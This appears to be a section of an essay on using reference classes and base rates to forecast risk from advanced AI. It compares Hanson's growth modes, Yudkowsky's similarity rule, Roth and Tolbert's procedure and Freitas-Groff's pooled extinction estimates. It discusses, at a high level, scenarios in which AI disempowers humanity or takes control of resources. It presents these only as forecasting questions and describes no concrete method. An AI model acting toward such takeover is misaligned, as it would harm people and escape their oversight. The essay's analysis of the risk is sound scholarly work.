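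The demand for reasons is fair, since leaving AI out of every reference class is as much a judgment as putting it into one. But parts of the argument prove less than they seem to. Two people who both use base rates can still end up as far apart as 1% and 50% if they weight the classes differently. The point about historians also counts against outside views, because if nobody can say why past inventions turned out as they did, it is hard to say whether AI shares whatever made them safe. And the sceptic claims that "this time is different" arguments have a poor record but gives no count, as Hanson also failed to do when he made a similar proposal in 2005.

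Some versions of the premise can also be tested against evidence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect very fast progress, bases the exception on a mechanism. It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, producing systems to which present arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. If ten years pass without such a loop, the prediction will have failed.

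One reader answered the sceptic by treating different questions separately rather than defending the premise in general. The reader thought the history of other technologies was a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But the reader found it dubious to infer from electricity, television and telephones that AI won't automate all mental work, since there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI could. The reader saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning for judging how likely powerful AI is to disempower humanity, and accepted that such reasoning is unreliable too.

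*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* also varies its comparisons by question, comparing AI with nuclear technology on risk, with the Industrial Revolution on the reorganisation of work, and with fifty years of computing on continuity. This makes sense if similarity depends on what one wants to know. Firms adopting AI have to train staff and change how they work, as firms adopting electricity did, so the cause of past delays is still present. But no earlier technology could have tried to take control from people, so the fact that none did is little evidence about whether AI could.

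### One class and two lessons

The best-known forecast that puts AI among earlier technologies is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They contrast their view with the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. They say past technological revolutions show that adoption is slow and uncertain, and they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

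The argument relies on a distinction between methods, applications and adoption, which each move at their own pace. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, give an example in which large language models are the method and a code editor built on them is the product. In early adoption, individuals use AI to make simple apps, and in the last stage, adaptation, software becomes extremely personalised. Fast progress in the first stage need not speed up the later ones. An IMF magazine feature (2025) reaches the same conclusion about speed from steam, electricity and computing.

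Even some opponents accept this part. *AI is not normal technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but it argues that the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

Manheim says he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as similar to past technological revolutions but disagrees with their prediction, and he draws a much gloomier lesson from those revolutions. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, he argues that the largest ones harmed most of the people who lived through them, whatever they did for later generations. He says that people had worse health and shorter lives for around ten thousand years after the invention of agriculture. Industrial towns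 brought pollution and disease, and mortality rose in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children.

Manheim's post is unusually open about how he collected his cases, and he admits that he had his conclusion before he looked for further evidence. He asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it listed agriculture, writing, metallurgy, fossil-fuelled industry, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When he asked about their near-term effects, the answer left out the harms. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people first affected, and ChatGPT gave him one for all five. He calls this a leading question and notes that ChatGPT's familiarity with his earlier work biased the answer further. His conclusion guided his selection of evidence, although ChatGPT chose the five transformations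 before he asked the leading question, and readers can discount the result because he disclosed the method.

Manheim also looks for exceptions, such as vaccines, sanitation and infection control, which helped people at once and kept helping. He suggests that technologies which change production and coordination tend to benefit the powerful first, and he puts AI with those. That step uses a model of AI to choose a narrower reference class. He grants that the cases are so few and so different that a forecaster's other views could easily overwhelm the base rate. He also asks whether the right class might be the arrival of a smarter species. His modest forecast is that if people in 2040 have superintelligent AI and agree that things have gone at least moderately well, the odds are 2 to 1 (about 67%) that they will also widely agree that there was a period when AI was clearly harmful on balance.

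One commenter replied that electricity and telecommunications had spread much more smoothly than industry, with fewer bad effects on late adopters. Another suggested that modern institutions might handle AI better, as Norway handled its oil better than poorer states did. The first objection matters for the comparison with Narayanan and Kapoor because electricity is one of their examples. Someone who thinks mainly of electricity will expect a gentler transition than someone who thinks of cotton mills, even if both call AI a major technology.

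The two forecasts conflict less than their tone suggests, since one is mostly about speed and the other about who gets hurt. A technology can spread slowly and do harm for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the downsides of normal AI to resemble those of earlier technologies, including inequality. Still, people who agree on the reference class can reach different forecasts, because they must also decide which members to emphasise, which outcome to measure and over what period. This counts against the charge of redundancy, because the record of each technology can correct what people assumed about it, but these choices also give a forecaster who wants a particular answer more ways to get it.

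### Technological history and the denial of 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that there is no reference class for extinction caused by AI, and a year later they drew lessons from electricity. These positions are consistent if the lessons concern how quickly people adopt a technology, because the 2024 essay approved of forecasting AI's economic effects. They also remain consistent about numbers, because the 2025 essay describes what they see as the median outcome and does not try to quantify probabilities.

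However, the 2025 essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a prescription as well as a description and a prediction, and the prescription covers catastrophic risk. The essay argues that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. A median forecast can't settle whether to take those measures, because someone whose median forecast is a slow and peaceful transition could also think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. If history provides no evidence about that chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024, then the history of electricity can't be their reason for ignoring it.

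They have since separated the two arguments. Responding to critics in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that many readers find the essay useful on economics but unconvincing on safety. They answer that their case about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, while their case about misuse depends on resilience, meaning many separate defenses across society. They argue that trying to stop the spread of AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. That argument could be sound even if AI were unlike every earlier technology, so it doesn't need a reference class.

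That leaves their refusal to compare AI with a new species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls their worldview "almost tautological" and adds that contradictory worldviews can each seem so to the people who hold them. If so, the history of electricity's adoption will not persuade a reader who already sees AI as a potential successor to humanity. That reader would need evidence about AI systems themselves, such as whether people can keep control of them as they become more capable.

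## Choosing the class by a test that does not depend on the conclusion

Several people have proposed rules for choosing a reference class without considering its base rate, which would answer the charge that the forecaster chose the class for the forecast it gives. Such a rule may still not help with AI, because it may select no class, or two classes with different base rates.

### Hanson's tested categories

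In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that people invent new categories and theories far too easily. He wanted them to test a category on nearby problems they know a lot about before relying on it for distant ones. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a LessWrong essay on forecasting, quotes this argument and a later clarification, in which Hanson said that he had never claimed AI has one true analogy and that he preferred categories a substantial research community had found useful on related problems. Yudkowsky's mock class of predictions by people whose names end in N fails this test because no research community has found it useful.

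Hanson's own candidate was the growth mode, a period with a steady doubling time. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits 54 estimates of world output over two million years with a few such modes, each faster than the one before. His preferred version has three economic modes and an average error of 1.7%. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. The speed-ups in the last column follow from his doubling times.

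| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | none to compare |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144-fold |

The date for industry is late because the transition to it was slow. In 2000 the world economy was still doubling only about every 15 years, and in the model that time was falling toward 6.3 years. To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

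The growth record contains nothing about AI, and Hanson made that connection separately in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Farming, mining, transport and similar sectors each make up a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them has little effect on total output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so machines that could replace human labour might speed up everything at once. The forecast depends on this causal argument as much as on the growth record.

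Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that the answer was too specific, because he did not think anyone should be able to say that the next growth mode will have a doubling time between a month and a year. A short calculation supports him. If each speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, as Hanson assumed, the next one is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. It therefore has only a 1 in 2 chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the earlier three. Leaving out brains and counting only the two economic transitions lowers the chance to 1 in 3.

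The answer also depends on which curve Hanson fitted. A simpler model, which adds up four modes and fits almost as well, gave possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message announcing the work, gave a range of one month to four years. The 2008 article gave a week to a month, based on speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, but dividing that article's 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits the earlier paper's 6.3-year doubling time better.

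Hanson was less confident than the figures imply. In a revision of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days, and in 2008 he said it would be foolish to expect every past pattern to continue. The objection about precision is sound, but it concerns how much he inferred from the record, not whether he chose the record because of the conclusion it supports.

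Hanson also checked the models against the past. Using only data up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it put the full arrival of industry at 2060. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. But industry was already under way in 1900, so this check doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen a new mode before it began.

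One can try that by applying Hanson's rule from inside the farming era. Dividing that era's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 3.7 to 6 years. The fitted value for industry is 6.3 years and the observed one is about 15, so the rule would have done far better than assuming that output would keep doubling every nine centuries. But the test is generous to the rule, because Hanson already knew about industry when he defined the modes, and one of the two speed-ups compares economic growth with the growth of brains.

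The class may well fail Hanson's own test. Economists routinely use exponential growth to describe particular periods, and many have modelled the Industrial Revolution as a change from one growth rate to another. But Hanson's forecast depends on a sequence of growth modes, and he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled all of history that way. Other researchers fit one continuously accelerating curve, in which the Industrial Revolution does not break the trend. Hanson rejected the simplest such curve because its average error was 10% and it reached infinite output in 2004. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had modelled the same history thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add nothing to verbal argument. Open Philanthropy draws a weaker lesson from the record, which is that growth has sped up before and 120 years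 of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration.

Hanson later restated his rule in *Vet Abstractions*, where he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they neglect it. He suggests checking a category against examples, or checking whether two related categories give consistent results, but admits there is no general way to check one. One commenter pointed out that respected communities have been wrong for centuries, as physicians were before the twentieth century, and wanted experiments or proofs instead of a community's approval.

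A well-tested category can also be irrelevant to the question. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the example of using economic eras to estimate the chance that a single bomb will cause human extinction. The mistake is obvious, but the essay suggests that people probably see it only because they have already thought about how bombs work. If so, Hanson's test can show that growth modes are a respectable category, but deciding whether they apply to AI takes some reasoning about AI.

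### Yudkowsky's similarity rule

Yudkowsky stated his own rule in the 2021 discussion of the term "outside view". If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and has no reference class. The rule compares only the features of the cases, so it cannot favour one conclusion over another as long as the outcome is not one of those features.

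Yudkowsky had applied the same idea earlier to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had compared advanced AI with software that gives people advice. Yudkowsky replied that a strong AI differs from Google Maps and Yelp far more than those two differ from each other. He added that plenty of software doesn't give advice, so Karnofsky might have defined the class after deciding on the conclusion.

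The verdict in that case seems right, but the rule needs a way to measure difference. Yudkowsky had argued in 2010 that nobody has a measure of similarity that picks the right class before the event. AI may well lie within the range of steam, electricity and the internet if the features measured are the cost of equipment and the time firms need to retrain staff, but it is far outside that range if they include whether the technology can form plans of its own. People who disagree about AI will also disagree about which features to measure.

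The rule also favours loose classes, because a new case fits more easily into a class whose members differ widely. Hanson's 2005 class of all events that someone called unprecedented is so varied that AI could hardly fall outside it. Yudkowsky's 2010 class of changes in what does the designing has only two earlier members, and they differ so much that AI passes easily. But two cases are too few for a useful base rate.

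Hanson thought the distinction missed his point. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argued that every prediction ignores some details and succeeds or fails depending on whether it keeps the important ones. In *Whence your abstractions*, Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky would accept nothing as similar enough to AI to be useful.

An analogy can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* cites Darwin, who thought an analogy made his hypothesis probable to a "slight degree", enough to justify investigating it. Archaeologists have interpreted odd marks on ancient Peruvian pots by comparing them with the marks that potters in Peru use today. If AI fails Yudkowsky's test for belonging to a class, comparing it with that class can still suggest what might happen, but can't provide a percentage.

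### Reichenbach's narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrowing a class tends to make its statistics less reliable. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, explains narrowness in terms of the number of properties that define the class, and each added property leaves fewer cases to count.

An American court faced this trade-off after officers at New York's Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 grams by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms. It used the narrowest possible class, Shonubi himself, and the judgment was set aside because it lacked "specific evidence". The next estimate used 117 Nigerian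 smugglers caught at the same airport between his first and last known trips. Critics asked why the class was not all smugglers at the airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using toll collectors as the class would have given a very different figure.

Hájek objected that classes do not form a single order from broad to narrow. The class of men over 80 kilograms and the class of men with dark hair are both narrower than the class of men, but neither is narrower than the other. This objection is decisive for AI because the class that fits best, AI systems more capable than people, is empty, so a forecaster must drop one of the two properties. Dropping "more capable than people" leaves present-day AI systems, for which Freitas-Groff's chance of killing everybody is at most about 0.1%. The other option is to drop "AI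 system", which leaves newly capable species, for which his highest figure for other species dying out is 67%. Reichenbach's rule rightly doesn't depend on either figure, but it also doesn't determine which class to use.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a different standard. He would divide a class only by properties that change the probability of the outcome, and would use the broadest class that no such property divides further. In symbols, a property *C* is relevant to an outcome *B* within a class *A* if

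P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*)

This explains why hair colour is irrelevant to how much heroin someone carries. But to apply it to AI, a forecaster would have to know whether being more capable than people changes an invention's chance of causing catastrophe, and no past invention has had that property.

### Fixing the list in advance

Another proposal is that forecasters decide how to choose reference classes before they formulate the question. One reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* objected that choosing and combining reference classes is itself a kind of inside view. Another replied that this is true only if the forecaster has a free choice. Someone who settles on a procedure in advance, such as a way to select ten experts to consult, can't adjust it to fit the answer.

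Fixing the reference class in advance works well for questions that come up repeatedly. The forecaster needs a dated list of cases, or a dated procedure for choosing them, and accepts whatever base rates result. For example, a transport ministry could decide this year to compare every future railway with all the railways it has built since 1980, and no official could later change the class to make a favoured line look cheap.

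With AI the date gives less protection, because people already know the approximate base rates. Asking a panel to draw up the list helps only if its members don't share a view of AI, and whoever picks the panel can guess their views. A list general enough to serve for every new technology would be hard to slant towards one answer about AI, but it might contain nothing that resembles AI in the ways that matter.

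Fixing the list of classes also does not settle how to weight them. If two people agree in advance to use Alexander's two classes, nobody can accuse them of picking classes to suit their conclusions, but they can still disagree completely about the weights and so about the forecast.

### Testing comparisons on past forecasts

A forecaster might avoid arguing about similarity by finding out which comparisons have led to accurate predictions. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. Some experts gave only their judgment. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast from the second group's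 answers.

Experts who relied on unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. The structured forecasts were right 46% of the time. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Working together did not make the experts more accurate.

The procedure separates the judgment of similarity from the forecast, which makes it harder for an expert to argue towards a favoured result. The danger remains, because the experts knew how their analogies had turned out. But if they had only been choosing analogies to fit their hunches, the structured forecasts should have been about as poor as the unaided ones. They were more accurate, which is evidence that comparisons can add information even when people choose them by judgment. The 60% is harder to interpret, because experts with that much relevant experience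 might have done better by any method. The 46% is more relevant to AI, because nobody has direct experience of a close analogue to superhuman AI, but even that figure comes from forecasts of disputes between people.

Chip speeds are one example from technology, though a single case can't show how often a method succeeds. For decades, chips carried out one instruction after another at ever higher speeds, and the trend survived several changes in how engineers built them. An outside view based on that record would have predicted that the trend would continue. It broke down in 2004 because smaller components no longer used proportionately less energy and the chips produced too much heat. *Model Combination and Adjustment* presents this as a success for people who understood the mechanism. In the comments, a researcher who later went through the industry's published roadmaps gave a more mixed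 account. The roadmaps had identified the main obstacles well in advance and had given about the right date for when progress might stop. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it actually would stop then, and the speeds projected in the 2001 to 2005 editions were far too high. The roadmaps described those speeds as targets, so it is unclear whether they count as failed forecasts.

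### Many predictions and one prediction

Testing works best when there are many predictions to score. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert consider such a case in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), where a model gives each person a probability, such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital. The model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the members is close to the share of them who return. Each patient belongs to many overlapping classes, such as those based on age, illness or sex. Earlier work in computer science had shown that one model can be consistent with every class on a long list, so the hospital doesn't have to choose a single class.

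Two models could both be consistent with every class on the list and still disagree about many patients. Roth and Tolbert treat the patients on whom the models disagree as a new class. Suppose that for 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients, one model gives an average risk of 30% and the other gives 10%. The hospital looks up how many of the 1,000 came back. Whatever the share is, at least one model is off by ten percentage points or more. If it is 25%, the second model is off by fifteen points, and the hospital corrects that model for those patients.

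In general, let ε be the largest disagreement the hospital will tolerate.

1. Collect the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share ε of all patients, stop.
2. Split them into those for whom the first model gives the higher risk and those for whom the second does. At least one group contains a share of ε/2 or more of all patients.
3. In that group the two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one model misses the true rate by more than ε/2. Correct it and begin again.

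Each correction lowers the model's squared error by on the order of ε³. The error can't fall below zero, so the process must end after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. In the paper's example, the models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and the aim is for them to agree to within five percentage points for 95% of people. That takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 records. Both models end up at least as accurate as they began.

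This is the best rule proposed for choosing a class without looking at the answer. The deciding class depends only on where the predictions differ, so neither side can pick it to suit itself, and the outcomes show who was wrong. But the rule requires outcomes for a large group, so it can't settle a single case. Roth and Tolbert also reject Buchholz's suggestion that neural networks can avoid the problem when data are plentiful, because equally accurate networks often give the same person different predictions.

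Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that superhuman AI will arrive by 2040 at 20% and another puts it at 80%. They disagree about a class with only one member, and nobody will know its outcome until the forecast is no longer needed. Even then, the outcome would not prove either forecaster wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen.

Forecasters could compare their methods on questions that come in large numbers, such as how many firms in each industry will adopt AI next year or how new systems will score on standard tests. If one forecaster's reference classes kept giving bad predictions on these questions, that would be a reason to trust those classes less for predictions about 2040, and the forecaster could not blame the choice of test. A good record would be weaker evidence, because someone might predict adoption accurately for years by comparing AI with electricity and learn nothing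 about when researchers will build a system that surpasses people.

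## Blending several reference classes

A forecaster who cannot defend one reference class against its rivals can pool several, combining their base rates by a stated rule with stated weights. A pooled forecast does not depend on a single comparison being right, and readers can see how much each comparison contributed. But the forecaster still has to choose the classes and their weights.

### Muehlhauser's proposal and Manheim's

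Luke Muehlhauser set out the idea in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), partly to resolve the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky's objection to the precision of Hanson's growth forecast showed the danger of relying on a single class, at least for hard questions. He advised forecasters to use many classes, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust the result for anything they know about how the particular case works.

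Muehlhauser gives the example of a visitor to San Francisco choosing a restaurant. The visitor has three outside views: online reviews, a friend's opinion, and the knowledge that he usually likes Asian food best. He weights them by how well each tends to predict his enjoyment of a meal, and picks a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of his outside views covers eating after this fruit, so he uses what he knows of its chemistry to predict that he won't much enjoy the dinner. This last step is an inside view, and Muehlhauser recommended it only to people who know something about the case and are very careful.

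Manheim gave similar advice in *Multitudinous outside views* seven years later, and said in the comments that he didn't think he had seen the earlier essay. He wrote that "hedgehogs know one reference class, but foxes consult many hedgehogs", adapting Tetlock's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many.

Weighting reference classes is harder in AI forecasting than in the restaurant example. The visitor has eaten many meals and can check whether the reviews or the friend predicted them better. Nobody has a record of which reference classes predict the effects of superhuman AI, so the relevance of each class is a matter of opinion.

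### Two rules for pooling

The simpler rule is the weighted average, applied above to Alexander's two classes. If two equally weighted classes have rates of 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% is odds of 1:9 and 1% is odds of 1:99. The forecaster averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. If *o*ᵢ is the odds in class *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight,

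log O = Σ *w*ᵢ × log *o*ᵢ

P(outcome) = O / (1 + O)

Averaging the log odds of 1% and 10% with equal weights gives odds of about 1:30, or a probability of 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post that uses these two figures as its example, argues for the plain average of the probabilities instead.

The two rules can give very different results when the figures are far apart. In one online debate about them, a commenter imagined two surveyors inspecting a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50%, and the other at one in ten trillion. The average is 25%, which is far too high to risk sleeping there. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 3 million, which sounds safe. The commenter thought it would be foolish to stay, since the pessimistic surveyor might be right.

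A defender of the geometric mean replied that the arithmetic mean gives too much weight to the highest estimate. If one expert in ten is alarmed, the arithmetic mean is at least a tenth of that expert's estimate, whatever the other nine believe. The defender also said that the geometric mean had scored better in large collections of real forecasts.

Those collections pooled the judgments of people who had each considered all the evidence they knew of. A base rate uses only one comparison, so the success of pooling those judgments may not carry over to base rates. The defender also recommends the plain average specifically for pooling models whose assumptions exclude one another. Reference classes fit that description if AI belongs in exactly one of them and nobody knows which. If AI partly resembles several classes, the argument for averaging is weaker.

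A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* described research on a similar difficulty in statistics, where a theoretically optimal way of weighting models often does worse in tests than cruder methods. The optimal method assumes that exactly one of the models is correct. If none is, it can put nearly all the weight on the one that is least wrong. The researchers got better predictions by weighting mixtures of models instead of single models. But they used data to find out which mixtures worked, and there are no such data for superhuman AI. A forecaster must decide without them whether AI belongs in one class or partly in several, so a prior belief about AI can affect even the choice of pooling rule.

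The geometric mean of the odds suits the adjustment that Muehlhauser recommends. If new evidence doubles the odds in every class, the forecaster gets the same result by doubling them before or after pooling. Averaging the rates gives a result that depends on the order. With rates of 1% and 10%, the result is 10.1% if the forecaster adjusts first and 10.4% if the forecaster pools first.

However, the geometric mean doesn't work with a rate of exactly 0 or 100%. A single zero makes the pooled figure zero, and Alexander's two classes, with rates of 0 and 100%, have no geometric mean. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next lowest figure in the list, and each 100% with the next highest. For three equally weighted rates of 0, 1% and 10%, the zero becomes 1% and the pooled figure is 2.2%. Replacing the zero with one in a million instead would give a pooled figure of 0.1%.

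### The study of AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to collect reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. He gathered several figures for each class, pooled them, and then pooled the classes. His fifty-year estimates of the chance of extinction are as follows.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
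| Newly capable species | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Present-day AI systems | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Major product defects | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| All classes | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The known threats include asteroids, gamma-ray bursts, nuclear war, climate change and biological attacks. For attacks, he took a published estimate of how the number of deaths varies and extended it to an attack that kills eight billion people. The data on product defects come mostly from recalls of cars, drugs and meat, together with rough guesses at how often a defect kills someone.

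He weighted figures equally unless he had a reason not to. He gave less weight to near-duplicate figures, and occasionally more to a class he found especially convincing. He gave the most weight to newly capable species, the next most to known threats, and far less to the other classes. The species class also has the highest average of the five, so it largely determines the overall average. At a weight of one half, that class would contribute 3.3 of the 3.75 percentage points.

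Averaging across all the classes gives a figure more than a hundred times higher than the geometric mean does. Freitas-Groff reports both, and his final range for extinction by 2070, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, is wider still. He calls the work rough, and the document has some inconsistencies. For example, the summary gives 6.69% for species, but the detailed section gives 8.24%.

His rule for replacing zeros strongly affects the figures for present-day AI systems. He fitted twelve statistical curves to past incidents involving AI and extended each to an incident that kills eight billion people. Nine of the curves gave an annual chance of zero. The lowest of the other three gave 0.0023%, so he substituted that for all nine zeros when calculating the geometric mean, which made it higher than the average. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he considers the class uninformative about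 extinction. The highest fifty-year figure he reports for it, 0.104%, must be a mistake, because it is lower than the geometric mean. It equals his highest ten-year figure, and the annual rates imply a fifty-year maximum of about 0.5%.

### Two classes worked by hand

The effect of the weights is easier to see with only two classes, such as known threats, which average 0.00539%, and newly capable species, which average 6.69%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of these two figures is about 3.3%. For the geometric mean, we convert them to odds of about 1:18,550 and 1:13.9. The square root of 18,550 × 13.9 is about 510, so the pooled odds are 1:510, a probability of 0.2%.

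| Weight on known threats | Weight on newly capable species | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.67% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 90% | 6.0% | 3.4% |

The average is very nearly 6.69% multiplied by the weight on species, because the figure for known threats is so small. Replacing that figure, 0.00539%, with zero would not change the table's middle row. With Alexander's two classes, the forecast equaled the weight on the deadly class. Here it is nearly proportional to the weight on species, but it stays below 7% because the record of other species gives a rate of 6.69%.

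The geometric mean is very sensitive to the low figure. If the chance of extinction from known threats were ten times smaller, the pooled figure with equal weights would fall from 0.2% to 0.06%. This is a serious drawback, because estimates of very unlikely events can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Freitas-Groff lists one threat, the collapse of the vacuum of space, with an annual chance of 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰. If that figure were left unchanged and given a twentieth of the weight within its class, it would lower the geometric mean by more than thirty orders of magnitude.

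### Judgment inside a single class

The figure for each class also depends on decisions that can change the result as much as the weights do. About half of all species of very large animals, such as mammoths, died out within tens of thousands of years of humans arriving. On that record alone, a newly capable species has about a 50% chance of wiping out another species of large animal.

Freitas-Groff then asks how many species belong in the reference class. If it contains only humans, the rate is 50%. But there are eight living species of great ape, counting humans, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average per great ape species is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. Dividing instead by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. He reports all three figures, which have an equally weighted average of about 19% and a geometric mean of odds of about 4%.

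The three figures are based on the same extinctions but differ in which species count as newly capable, and that depends on what made humans dangerous. If tool use and a large brain were enough, then chimpanzees and gorillas belong in the class, and their harmlessness is reassuring. If it took some further ability that only humans have, the other apes are irrelevant and 50% is the right figure. A forecaster has to think about AI itself to judge which kind of ability AI will have.

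His highest figure, 67%, is the share of megafauna genera, or groups of closely related species, that disappeared. Counting species instead gives half. The figure also depends on the region. Humans wiped out between 62% and 80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Applying the higher range to AI assumes that AI will also arrive suddenly, which is itself a disputed forecast.

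Turning these rates into a fifty-year forecast requires an assumption about how quickly AI will act. If AI moves at the pace of a biological species, the human record implies almost no extinctions in the first fifty years. Freitas-Groff also considers measuring time in computations instead of years, using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of when superhuman AI will arrive and how much computing it will use. On that assumption, AI could get through the equivalent of the whole human record within fifty years. Combining the two assumptions lowers the average for species from 8.91% over a species' lifetime to 6.69% over fifty years. The base rate therefore depends partly on a forecast of AI progress that doesn't come from the animal data.

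The difficulty with the class of product defects is deciding which outcome to count. About 58.5% of car models had a recall within fifty years of production, but the estimated chance that a car's owner dies from a defective component is less than 1 in 20 million. Freitas-Groff includes both and gives the class as a whole little weight. He treats recalls with a risk of death as an upper bound, since a defect that kills a driver is much less severe than one that kills everybody. But he gives some weight to ordinary recalls because, on some views, any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic.

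### What the rates can rule out

Blending is a promising answer to the charge of redundancy, because the record can limit the forecast whatever the weights are. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest rates on the list. If a forecaster accepts the five averages in the study's table, no choice of weights can give a chance of extinction above 6.69%. Two people who accept those averages but disagree completely about what AI resembles would still have to agree that a forecast of 50% needs further argument.

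That limit is only as reliable as the 6.69% figure, which is itself a blend. A critic could separate the species class into its components and put all the weight on the share of genera that died out, which would give 67%. The record does not rule out a 50% forecast, but to reach it the critic would have to put about three-quarters of the weight on that single figure and the rest on known threats.

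The limit on low forecasts is stricter. With the same two class averages, a forecaster who puts just 1% of the weight on newly capable species gets about a 0.07% chance of extinction. To get below 0.01% (1 in 10,000) by averaging, the forecaster must give that class less than 0.07% of the weight. Hardly anyone could justify being that sure that the comparison with humans and other animals is irrelevant. The geometric mean imposes no such limit, since it gives 0.006% when the weight on species is 1%. A person who expects AI to be safe could therefore avoid the problem by using the geometric mean instead.

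Counting cases can also correct a guessed base rate, such as Alexander's 100% for successor species. One reader of the 2023 study suggested a similar class, the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. After looking into the research, Freitas-Groff replied that climate change seemed to have caused most of those extinctions. He thought that perhaps one species in about eighteen, not counting those that disappeared through interbreeding, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, most likely the Neanderthals. He found the estimate too uncertain to include as a separate class, but it was close to his other species figures, so he gave those figures more weight.

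Replacing Alexander's 100% with one in eighteen lowers the rate to about 6%. Someone who gives equal weight to that class and to major inventions then gets a forecast of about 3% instead of 50%, without changing any beliefs about AI. The forecast still depends on what counts as extinction, since someone who thinks absorption into a more capable species would be a disaster will want to count those cases too.

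Freitas-Groff was surprised that the reference classes suggested such a large role for AI compared with the risk of extinction. The classes gave an average of roughly 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, against 0.03% to 4% for extinction. He said afterwards that the work had made him think AI more important and extinction less likely, though his own estimates stayed above the priors in the study. If the classes had merely reflected his earlier beliefs, they should not have surprised him. This is only one person's account, and the figure for AI control isn't a measure of disaster, because it includes resources that AI systems might manage on people's behalf.

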